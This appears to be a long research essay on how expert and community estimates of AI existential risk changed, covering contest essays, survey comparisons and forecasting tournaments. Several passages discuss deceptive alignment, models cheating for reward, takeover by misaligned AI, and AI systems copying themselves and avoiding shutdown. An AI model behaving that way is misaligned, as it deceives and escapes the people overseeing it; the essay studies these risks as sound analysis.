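David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that *deceptive alignment* has less than a 1% chance of arising by default. A deceptively aligned model has the wrong goal, realises that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue that goal later. Wheaton pointed out that such a model would need to have goals, care about what happens after the current training episode, understand what its trainers want, and be aware of its own situation. He argued that these traits are likely to develop in a harmless order. A language model learns from text what people mean by following instructions and behaving ethically before it has any goals of its own, so later training can make that its goal. Training also rewards a model for doing better on the current examples, which gives it no reason to develop goals that it could achieve only years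 later.

The argument depends on developers continuing to start from models trained on text and to introduce long-term goals late. Wheaton also set aside other ways training can go wrong, including systems that pursue reward directly and learn to cheat for it. Jenner and Treutlein had emphasised a similar fault in their reply to Grace. If a judge who put the risk at 20% and attributed half of it to deceptive alignment were completely convinced by Wheaton, the estimate would fall to just over 10%. It would fall less if the judge came to think the other faults were more likely instead.

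Zach Freitas-Groff, who also won a second prize, looked for historical cases that could provide a starting estimate. His reference classes included species that died out after a more capable one appeared, inventions that people had feared, governments and corporations, and consumer products with serious defects. His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how he combined these classes, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. He estimated that AGI would come to control a much larger share of humanity's resources, averaging 16% to 26%. He expected the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the figures for extinction and control, since people could survive and still permanently lose power.

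No past species, invention or company closely resembles an AGI that makes plans. Freitas-Groff acknowledged this and offered the numbers as a first step, to be adjusted by judgement. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on the results, thought reference classes of this kind were very weak evidence even if the analysis was basically right. Freitas-Groff said the exercise led him to think extinction less likely and AI more important than he had before, though his final probabilities were all higher than those the reference classes suggested.

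In an essay that won a third prize, Michael Cohen argues that a sufficiently advanced AI system that only imitates people should be safe. No human has ever taken over the world and killed everyone, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation. Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six counterarguments, including one from deceptive alignment, in a later version, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Several of those counterarguments assume that some part of the imitator could become an agent with its own plans.

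Cohen has also helped to show that his conclusion applies to few current AI systems. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learning agents. Developers begin with a model that only predicts text, then train it to earn reward while penalising it for straying too far from the original. Cohen and his colleagues argue that this penalty can fail to restrain the model. A reader could accept everything in Cohen's prize essay without changing their estimate of the risk from the systems companies are building. The essay does offer a reason to build a different kind of system, but this would lower the risk only if developers chose to build it.

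### The dispute over Bates's average

Alex Bates, who won the other third prize, made the most direct attempt to change the Future Fund's number. Bates had written the essay for that competition and concluded that the risk was about 1.6%. The argument is about what happens when people are very unsure about each step in a chain like Carlsmith's, and it makes no new claim about AI.

Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities at each step. A computer then drew one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where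 the risk is low, and recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether we do.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 results. Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the plain mean, 9.7%. Under the Future Fund's rules, persuading Beckstead to adopt 1.6% would have earned $1.5 million, while persuading him to adopt 9.7% would not have earned even the $500,000 prize.

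Beckstead had defined his probabilities as fair betting odds, which favours the plain mean if each of the 5,000 results represents a world we are equally likely to live in. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are different forecasters' opinions. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, defended the geometric mean in the comments by citing its record on complex questions. Bates's results fall between these cases because they began as people's opinions, but the simulation turned them into a distribution of possible worlds.

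Sevilla thought the averaging was a minor fault and that Bates's real mistake was treating the steps as independent. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect society to respond badly, and mixing answers from different people removes that connection. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 90% for each. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 1% and 81%, which average 41%. If their answers are mixed at random, the possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and the average drops to 25% even though neither person has changed their mind. Sevilla would have calculated each respondent's total and then averaged the totals. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, at first suspected that the geometric mean was a trick, but after rereading the essay he agreed that assuming independence was the greater error.

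This criticism doesn't undermine Bates's point about uncertainty, but it removes most of the reason to adopt 1.6%. Soares had also complained that Carlsmith's estimate was too low because it ignored what the steps have in common.

### What Schukraft said about the result

The remaining first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. The choice surprised several readers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, and another commenter thought it obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. Sanders replied that investors have a strong incentive to be right, so their disbelief is some evidence. Even if the essay is entirely right, it supports lowering only the probability of AGI in the coming decades, because it does not address how dangerous AGI would be once it arrived.

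On the day of the announcement, a reader named Chris Leong asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. The winning entries seemed to him to suggest that the foundation was now less worried, and he asked by how much. Schukraft answered that the foundation had no single view, since its staff held a range of opinions. Even for the staff who had judged the contest, he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own position.

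Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate in one of the ways the rules described, and if so how. Schukraft's announcement doesn't include the panel's estimates, so they can't be compared with the earlier range of 5% to 50%. Schukraft explains that the estimates can't be inferred from the list of winners either, because the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays and liked some entries for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft thought a different panel might reasonably have chosen different winners.

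Schukraft's statement is still the best available evidence of the contest's effect on its judges' beliefs. It makes a dramatic change, such as a typical judge going from 20% to 2%, unlikely. A modest change would fit his words, and it would more probably have been downward, because the winners were sceptical and most of the score was for changing beliefs. But he was speaking informally for a group whose estimates differed by a factor of 19 in odds, and "a ton" could mean different things to each of them.

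### The choice of judges

Two days after *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited entries, Thorstad asked whether the foundation would consider a broader panel of judges. He wrote that effective altruists tend to have strong and unusual views about the future of AI, and that judges who better represented the field would make the contest more credible. He cited research suggesting that like-minded groups often drift toward groupthink and more extreme opinions when they deliberate. Social scientists would expect a contest judged this way mostly to confirm what the group already believed.

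Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He thought the judges might miss an excellent point in an essay by someone with a very different outlook because they were unfamiliar with its style and conventions. He and his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided against them, because the contest was meant to update the foundation's own thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent that. A forum member who posts as Larks argued more bluntly that if the foundation put a social conservative on the panel, an entrant might win with arguments that Open Philanthropy didn't find compelling, and the foundation would learn nothing from the result.

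Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling are not necessarily the ones that are compelling. He said the foundation's own staff were the right judges if it wanted arguments that they found compelling, but that if it wanted the truth about AI risk, it should follow the usual practice for scientific prizes and use anonymous review and a panel of recognised experts, with at most one or two of its own people. He also objected to discouraging essays of more than 5,000 words. David Mathers, another participant, suggested that the foundation could commit to acting on the judgement of a more diverse group. That would be a bigger reform than changing who awards a prize, because it would change whose opinion directs the grants.

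The two sides wanted to learn different things from the contest. Employees were the right judges for testing whether criticism would change the foundation's estimates, because the estimates were their own, but they were less suited to judging whether the criticism was correct. If they remained mostly unmoved, the essays might have been weak, or people who had spent years on one view of AI might have been hard to persuade. The Future Fund had planned for this problem by arranging for independent superforecasters to review leading entries. It kept the main decisions for itself, but the superforecasters could recommend additional prizes of $200,000 or more if they thought its staff had wrongly refused a large one. If Open Philanthropy had done the same and reported both verdicts, readers could have seen whether outsiders found the essays more persuasive than its staff did.

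### What grants can and cannot show

Spending is a poor substitute for the missing second set of probabilities, because the probability of catastrophe is only one of the things that determine a sensible budget. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has to decide each year how much to give to AI safety, whether or not it publishes an estimate of the risk. But a rise or fall in its grants between 2024 and 2026 would not reliably show whether critics had changed that estimate.

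How much a funder should spend also depends on the quality of the available projects. Suppose critics persuade a funder to lower its estimate from 10% to 5%, while better research methods and more experienced applicants triple the fraction of the risk that each million dollars removes. Each million dollars now reduces the risk by one and a half times as much as before, so the funder should probably spend more despite its lower estimate. New AI models can improve projects by giving safety researchers more realistic systems to study.

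A funder's grants also depend on what other donors do. A field that nobody else supports usually has good projects waiting for money, and a funder may increase its grants because a rival has left. Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report after FTX collapsed. That payment reflected a gap in funding, so it isn't evidence of growing alarm.

A change in a funder's spending doesn't necessarily reflect a change in its beliefs. The Future Fund's grants for AI ended when it lost its money in November 2022, but Beckstead's note on the bankruptcy does not mention any change in his probabilities.

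Some of the spending funds research that tests the estimates themselves. In December 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the persuasion tournament that Schukraft later called the best recent challenge to the foundation's views. Bates likewise wanted funders to put significantly more resources into finding out whether the risk is high or low. A foundation that followed this advice would spend more on AI because it had become less sure of its estimate.

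Large changes in belief may also barely affect a budget. Bates's 1.6% is about a tenth of Beckstead's 15%, yet Bates thought most AI safety work that had been cost-effective would remain so, because few people had worked on it and so much was at stake. Ord had said much the same about the difference between 10% and 2%. Grants would be better evidence of a change of mind if the funder gave a changed probability as the reason for a new budget, or if it cut its AI grants while its assets, the other donors and the supply of good projects stayed about the same.

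## Reading the community surveys as a series

Open Philanthropy published a range of estimates from before its essay contest but none from after it, though surveys of the wider community include later figures. Organisers asked people working on existential risk for probabilities of AI catastrophe in August 2020, May 2021 and February 2026, and the medians were 10%, 20% and 25%. Most of the critiques appeared between the second survey and the third. The organisers put different questions to different people each time, so the higher median in 2026 may not mean that the community grew more worried over that period.

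### What each survey asked

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey, published in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a hostile system taking control, a war that AI made possible, and a future in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall far short of their potential. It could even include a nuclear war that a well-designed AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one. When a reader raised that case, one of the organisers said they had meant to include it but were unsure whether respondents had understood the question that way.

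The median probability of such a catastrophe at any time was 10%, and the mean was 23%. For the next fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. Eight months later, Carlsmith published the same 5% estimate for a narrower event over almost the same period.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ran a shorter survey in May 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and its staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. The survey went to about 117 people, most of them at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and two university research groups, and 44 answered. Bensinger asked how likely each of two problems was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The problems were too little technical research on AI safety and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

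The 2026 figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Before the event, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication, which ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
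|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently | None | 75 of 135 | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | The same | 50 years | 75 of 135 | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021, first question | Much less valuable future because of too little technical safety research | None | 44 of about 117 | 20% | About 30% |
| May 2021, second question | Much less valuable future because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | None | 44 of about 117 | 30% | About 40% |
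| February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 59 who agreed to publication | 25% | 34% |

### Why 10%, 20% and 25% are not a trend

The 2020 definition covered nearly everything in Bensinger's second question, plus war and deliberate misuse. A group with consistent views should have given the broader event the higher probability, but the median for the narrower one was three times as high nine months later. Researchers' estimates are unlikely to have tripled in that time, so most of the gap probably comes from who answered and how the organisers asked.

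That gap, between 10% and 30%, is a 3.9-fold difference in odds, larger than the threefold difference between the first survey (10%) and the last (25%). If two surveys less than a year apart can differ by that much, a threefold difference in odds over almost six years is weak evidence that anyone became more worried.

Bensinger suggested that the answer format was one cause. Clarke and his colleagues had asked respondents to choose from a menu of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, and Bensinger thought this made low answers seem normal. His own respondents could type in any number. Clarke pointed to the wording, since "existential catastrophe" and a future drastically less valuable than it could have been are supposed to mean nearly the same thing, but the second sounds more likely. The comments on Bensinger's survey support this. One respondent answered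 50% to the second question, then added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%, a difference of nearly a factor of six in odds.

The 2026 question does not mention AI, so a respondent who worries about engineered pandemics or nuclear war would include them. One respondent wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. AI made up 60% of the total risk in Ord's 2020 estimates. If AI made up the same share of the Summit median respondent's 25% estimate, it would account for 15 percentage points. If its share were 90%, it would account for 22.5.

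Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. Some counted any permanent loss of control, but others excluded futures in which humans deliberately hand over control to successors who share their values. One put extinction below 10% and thought there was a significant chance of a disempowerment that might not be bad. The deadline has the opposite effect, because the headline questions in 2020 and 2021 had none and so included catastrophes after 2100.

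The apparent rise also depends on using Bensinger's first question. With his second, the medians are 10%, 30% and 25% and the means are 23%, 40% and 34%, so the series ends with a fall. Neither version is a better guide than the other. (Among AI researchers outside the movement, Grace (2022) found a median of 5%, the same as in 2016.)

### Researchers who had changed their reasons by 2020

Clarke and his colleagues also asked respondents how their views had changed over time, and the answers are better evidence of changed minds than any comparison between the medians. They described the scenario most readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of its likelihood since their first year in the field.

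Garfinkel had been criticising this scenario since 2018, and his long interview about it came out the month before the survey. By then Christiano and others had published alternatives, including one in which many AI systems learn to seek influence and another in which they pursue easily measured goals that gradually crowd out what people want. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and they gave each of the five scenarios listed a median probability between 10% and 12.5%. Someone who put the total risk at 10% and followed those medians would have assigned about one percentage point to the classic scenario.

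So the critics could have persuaded most of the field to doubt the classic argument without lowering the total risk estimate, as in Garfinkel's "justification drift". The 69% figure doesn't prove that they did. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents might have come to think other disasters would happen first, without finding a sudden leap in capability any less plausible. The figure also relies on respondents' memories of their earlier beliefs, and the published results don't identify what changed their minds.

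Bensinger found a further hint of a decline. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than a 10% chance on a claim similar to the one in his first question. When he tested this in 2021, only 11 of the 19 qualifying respondents (58%) did. He thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but it also made him doubt his original prediction. Nobody had measured the 2017 level, so there may have been no decline.

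### How an average can rise when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 100 people answer a survey. Forty put the risk at 2% and sixty put it at 15%. By the next round, thirty of the forty have stopped answering, and everyone else gives the same number as before.

First round: (40 × 2% + 60 × 15%) / 100 = 9.8%

Second round: (10 × 2% + 60 × 15%) / 70 = 13.1%

The mean has risen by a third only because the mix of respondents changed. The median stays at 15% in this example, but medians can jump too. If 55 people had said 2% and 45 had said 15%, losing 30 of the first group would have moved the median from 2% to 15%.

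Bensinger's results show how the mix of respondents can affect a survey's average. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a page where readers guessed the results in advance, splits the answers to his first question by employer. Respondents from MIRI gave a mean of 70%, while those who named a different employer gave about 19%. MIRI supplied five of the 27 people who named an employer, so the mean for all 27 was about 28%. If MIRI had supplied only one in 43, as it did in the 2020 survey, the same two group means would have given an average of about 20%.

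But MIRI respondents don't account for the whole gap between the two surveys. On Bensinger's second question, respondents who named an employer other than MIRI averaged 28%, compared with 23% for the broader event in 2020. OpenAI staff, whom Clarke and his colleagues had not surveyed, don't explain the gap either, because their mean was about 21%.

In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, one commenter suspected that people understate the risk in public to avoid seeming strange. The commenter recalled giving unusually low probabilities when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. MichaelA, who kept the database of estimates that included Garfinkel's and Fodor's, pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone couldn't explain the difference. He suspected that something about this survey had attracted people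 with high estimates or encouraged respondents to give them.

Composition effects are a particular problem when testing whether the critiques worked, because a successful critique can change who answers the survey. A researcher who comes to believe that the risk is 1% has less reason to stay in AI safety, attend its summits or answer surveys about it. If that researcher leaves, the average estimate among those who remain goes up. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the blogger Scott Alexander noted a similar weakness in older surveys of AI experts, since people who think the subject is silly may not respond. A survey of people who chose to work on AI risk may miss sceptics even if everyone invited responds.

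### The dispute over the 2026 sample

The Summit's organisers acknowledged that their respondents had probably already concluded that existential risks deserve attention, and that publishing only the answers of those who consented added further bias. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, went further and said the organisers had selected heavily for people who agreed with the cluster of views around Constellation and Trajan House, workspaces in Berkeley and Oxford popular with effective altruists. He estimated that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He disliked organisers inviting people who broadly agree, giving them essays by the cluster's most prominent members, then polling them and presenting the result as what leaders in the field believe.

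An organiser accepted that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought Kulveit overstated the influence of the reading. The organisers had recommended some memos at the start and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading much, but admitted to not having full data.

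Kulveit's complaint about the memos mainly affects a different part of the survey. The memos he had in mind argued for more work on the danger that a small group of people could use AI to seize power, and the organisers had asked respondents how to divide resources among such problems. His complaint about the guest list affects the 25% directly. Another commenter named several groups that the "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" label leaves out, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented. The commenter was more concerned that such a large gathering mixes a few influential thinkers with many people who are not leaders in any strong sense. (*Summit on Existential Security 2023*, which announced an earlier edition, describes an invitation-only event for about 160 people.)

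The simplest objection, made by the critic titotal, was that a group of "AI safety leaders" consists of people who were worried enough about AI to become AI safety leaders. He suspected that this selection also affected their AGI forecasts, though to a lesser degree, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers.

The spread of answers supports him. None of the 59 respondents gave less than 5%, on a question that covered every possible cause. Seven of the twelve reviewers in Carlsmith's published table had given less than 5% for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Some of them might have given more than 5% for all causes by 2100, but nobody at the Summit gave an estimate close to Thorstad's one in five million or the other very low ones. The survey covered a group of people who were committed practitioners in February 2026, so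 it can't show whether sceptical arguments had persuaded others to give up that commitment.

### Forecasters who answered more than once

Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on questions about geopolitics and technology, produced estimates in 2022 that look similar to the Summit's. Sempere, who published his sceptical essay the following year, co-founded the group and was one of the eleven participants. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented people from building the necessary systems. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The organiser removed the highest and lowest before taking the geometric mean of odds.

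The FTX Foundation asked Samotsvety's forecasters for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. They estimated 38%, more than twice the Future Fund's 15%, although they counted any catastrophe that AI caused and the fund counted only loss of control.

To measure how much the group's ties to effective altruism mattered, the organiser looked separately at the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. Their estimates were 14% rather than the full group's 25%, and 23% rather than 38%, which roughly halves the odds in both cases. Even these lower figures are far above the 1% that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the following year for Carlsmith's premises. Most of Samotsvety's members had also read Carlsmith's report and discussed it section by section. The organiser had expected a lot of scepticism from those discussions,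 but found that almost everyone put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters studied the same argument and reached very different estimates, so forecasting skill evidently isn't enough to settle the question.

The group met again in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, but only to forecast when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety (2023) reported an average of 81% for AGI by 2100, up from 73%, under a somewhat different definition. If the forecasters still thought AGI just as dangerous, this would have raised their overall estimate of catastrophe by about a tenth. Their reasons for the change included using the newest AI systems, watching investment grow, and spending more time on the arguments, including the worry that they had heard a biased selection of them. That worry later became a central theme of Sempere's essay. Some forecasters still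 gave weight to sceptical base rates, but the group as a whole relied more than before on picturing AI progress year by year.

Nearly the same forecasters took part both times, so a change in who responded is less likely to explain any shift in the answers here than in the other surveys. But the second round left out the question about catastrophe.

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) describes an even better-timed survey, from a project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. In October and November 2022, as readers were first responding to Grace's critique, MichaelA and MaxRa asked 229 people with knowledge of AI governance how high they thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was. The survey received 107 responses, more than any of the three above. MichaelA and MaxRa left the results out of their public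 post and put them in a separate folder with rules about sharing. Since they surveyed people only once, the answers could at most provide a baseline for a later round.

### Priority ratings in the EA Survey

The EA Survey, which has collected views from across the movement since the mid-2010s, better represents people who never attend a summit. Respondents rate how highly effective altruists should prioritise each cause, rather than estimating the probability of catastrophe. The scale runs from 1 (should get no resources) to 5 (should be the top priority), and 4 means "near-top priority".

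| Survey | Responses on causes | Result for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | Well behind global poverty, the clear favourite |
| 2018 | | More "top priority" answers than climate change |
| 2019 | 1,687 people chose at least one top priority | Fewer "top priority" answers than climate change, but a higher average rating |
| 2020 | | Average rating up on 2019 |
| November–December 2022 | About 3,000 | Up again, and roughly level with global poverty and biosecurity at the top |
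| 2024 | About 1,850 | Up again to just under 4, level with global health and poverty in first place; 35% called it the top priority |

The surveys show a possible dip only in 2019, the year after Garfinkel's London talk, and it is weak evidence that the critics had an effect. Rethink Charity, which ran the survey, did not consider the difference between AI risk and climate change very substantial. Climate change was also gaining support in those years, so AI risk could have fallen behind it without losing support. Rethink Charity listed other possible causes, including an unrepresentative sample and an influx of members who cared about the climate, and said it couldn't tell which were responsible without following the same people over time.

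The surveys show no drop in the average rating of AI risk after the main run of critiques. AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes whose average rating rose between the end of 2022 and 2024, while biosecurity's fell. The main survey did not run in 2023, so it could have missed a short decline that year. In a supplementary survey from December 2023 to January 2024, organisers asked about 600 people how they would divide the movement's resources, and the average share for AI risk was 23.2%. They had not asked that question before, so the answers can't show whether views had changed.

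Members could give AI risk a higher priority rating while lowering their estimate of the risk, especially if they agree with Ord that 10% and 2% call for much the same action. Ratings also depend on values. Jamie E and David_Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, found that respondents who gave great weight to the very long-term future, or who were comfortable with projects that would probably fail but could do enormous good, tended to rate AI risk higher. A member could adopt either view and raise the rating without thinking AI any more dangerous. Priorities and risk estimates also diverged at the Summit, where the median respondent saw a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment, yet on average the group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

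Changes in who responds could also affect the EA Survey's averages. On average, highly engaged members rate AI risk above every other cause, while less engaged members rate climate change and global poverty much higher than highly engaged members do. Over a thousand fewer people rated causes in 2024 than in 2022. If less engaged members were more likely to drop out, the average rating for AI risk would have risen even if everyone who stayed gave the same rating as before. Jamie E and David_Moss warned that earlier trends might partly reflect this kind of change, so they also split the results by engagement. Splitting them this way doesn't show changes in who makes up each engagement level.

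In the 2019 survey, 42% of the 1,944 respondents who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they first became involved. Most of those who switched had started with global poverty, and a majority had moved towards reducing existential risks and other work on the long-term future. So members were changing their minds before most of the critiques appeared, mainly in the direction the critics would later oppose.

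### What a repeated panel would add

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions at intervals. It would have detected the composition effect in the example above, provided the organisers kept contacting the thirty people who dropped out, including any who had left AI safety. It would also reveal changes that cancel out. If half the members doubled their odds after seeing a new model and the other half halved theirs after reading a critique, the average log-odds would not move, but the individual records would show both changes.

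Clarke's 2020 survey and Bensinger's 2021 survey both went to researchers at MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so some people probably answered both. If each respondent had used a private code and the organisers had agreed on one shared question, they could have compared the same researchers' answers across the two years without identifying anyone. Bensinger published individual answers without names, but nobody can match them to the 2020 answers.

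Members of a useful panel would estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by a fixed date, separately from other risks, and give a second estimate that assumes AGI has been built. They would also list the critiques and replies they had read since the previous round. Timing would matter as much as the questions, because an annual survey would have recorded the effects of Grace's critique and ChatGPT's release as a single change.

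## Studies that measured beliefs before and after argument

The community surveys never followed the same people from one round to the next, but researchers have questioned three smaller groups before and after an argument. Participants gave a probability, heard the opposing case and gave a probability again, so any shift is much less likely to come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute ran two of these studies, in 2022 and 2023, with both sceptics and people worried about AI. In 2026 a physicist and an AI safety campaigner questioned a Harvard audience before and after a talk on the danger of extinction from AI.

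### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, including researchers from leading AI laboratories, graduate students, and people who studied existential risk at think tanks. Over several stages, the participants made forecasts, explained them and argued in teams, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasive argument.

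*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports median forecasts for 2100. AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' odds were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction.

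*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament in which participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. It found that neither side materially changed the other's views. The tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, so participants could not take that major AI development into account.

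Some readers doubted that the forecasters had really engaged with the case for AI risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never encountered it before and could not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant recalled that team discussion had dwindled. Another, who spent a lot of time on a forum where people took AI seriously, admitted they were unprepared to explain why the technology was underrated.

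### Eight weeks of structured argument

The institute designed its second study partly to answer these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Open Philanthropy funded the study, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 and dealt only with AI.

In the tournament, all eleven sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the organisers wanted eleven people who would probably give more than 10%. They began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and the effective altruism community. The concerned group therefore came from much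 the same circles as Carlsmith's reviewers and the people who answered the community surveys.

Participants debated on a private forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that divided them. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and could question AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

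Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this more narrowly than Ord does, as human extinction or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. A future where AI systems ruled a large, prosperous human population would not count.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds, because the concerned group's odds went from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times. The sceptics' mean fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is unclear whether they became more worried as a group.

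Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

| Before | After | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI takeovers that don't quickly lead to extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Greater public awareness, which made a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People had taken the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of *Homo sapiens* driving related species to extinction looked less bleak |
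| 21% | 18% | Regulation now seemed likely to reduce the risk |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

Judging by the reasons participants gave, the sceptics had little influence. Three of the six cited how governments or the public were responding to AI in the weeks after GPT-4's release. Argument may have helped persuade one of those three, who went from 21% to 18%, because the sceptics kept stressing that society would respond and this person had previously left regulation out of the calculation. The participant who explicitly credited the discussions moved from 65% to 55% by putting 10% on takeovers without extinction. Ord would still count most of those takeovers as existential catastrophes, so this participant may not have become any less worried about existential catastrophe as he defines it.

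The group's median fell only because one participant, whose estimate was in the middle of the group, went from 25% to 20%, citing the public reaction to AI. If that person had stayed at 25%, the median would have too.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because of concern about a period when AI systems would have growing control over people but not yet be clearly superior. Another doubled an estimate simply because most people's were higher. One lowered an estimate after working through Carlsmith's premises, which gave a figure about a hundredth of the sceptic's previous one.

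### Why the disagreement lasted

The disagreement does not seem to come from ignorance of the other side's arguments. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents wrote. For example, concerned participants knew the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for the risk is mostly theoretical.

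Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant with the alias Yael initially put the chance of AI catastrophe at 22.9%, and would have moved to 30.5% if the answer was yes and 19.4% if it was no. A sceptic with the alias Blake would have stayed close to 0.2% either way, so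 a yes would widen the gap between them and a no would narrow it. Weighing both possibilities, the researchers expected the answer to remove about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which feature heavily in public debate, made even less difference.

The groups agreed more when asked about less extreme events and longer periods. The last column shows the concerned group's odds divided by the sceptics'.

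| Event | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final answers | 0.12% | 20% | About 210 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | About 47 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | About 6.5 |
| Any of the same six over the next thousand years | 30% | 40% | About 1.6 |

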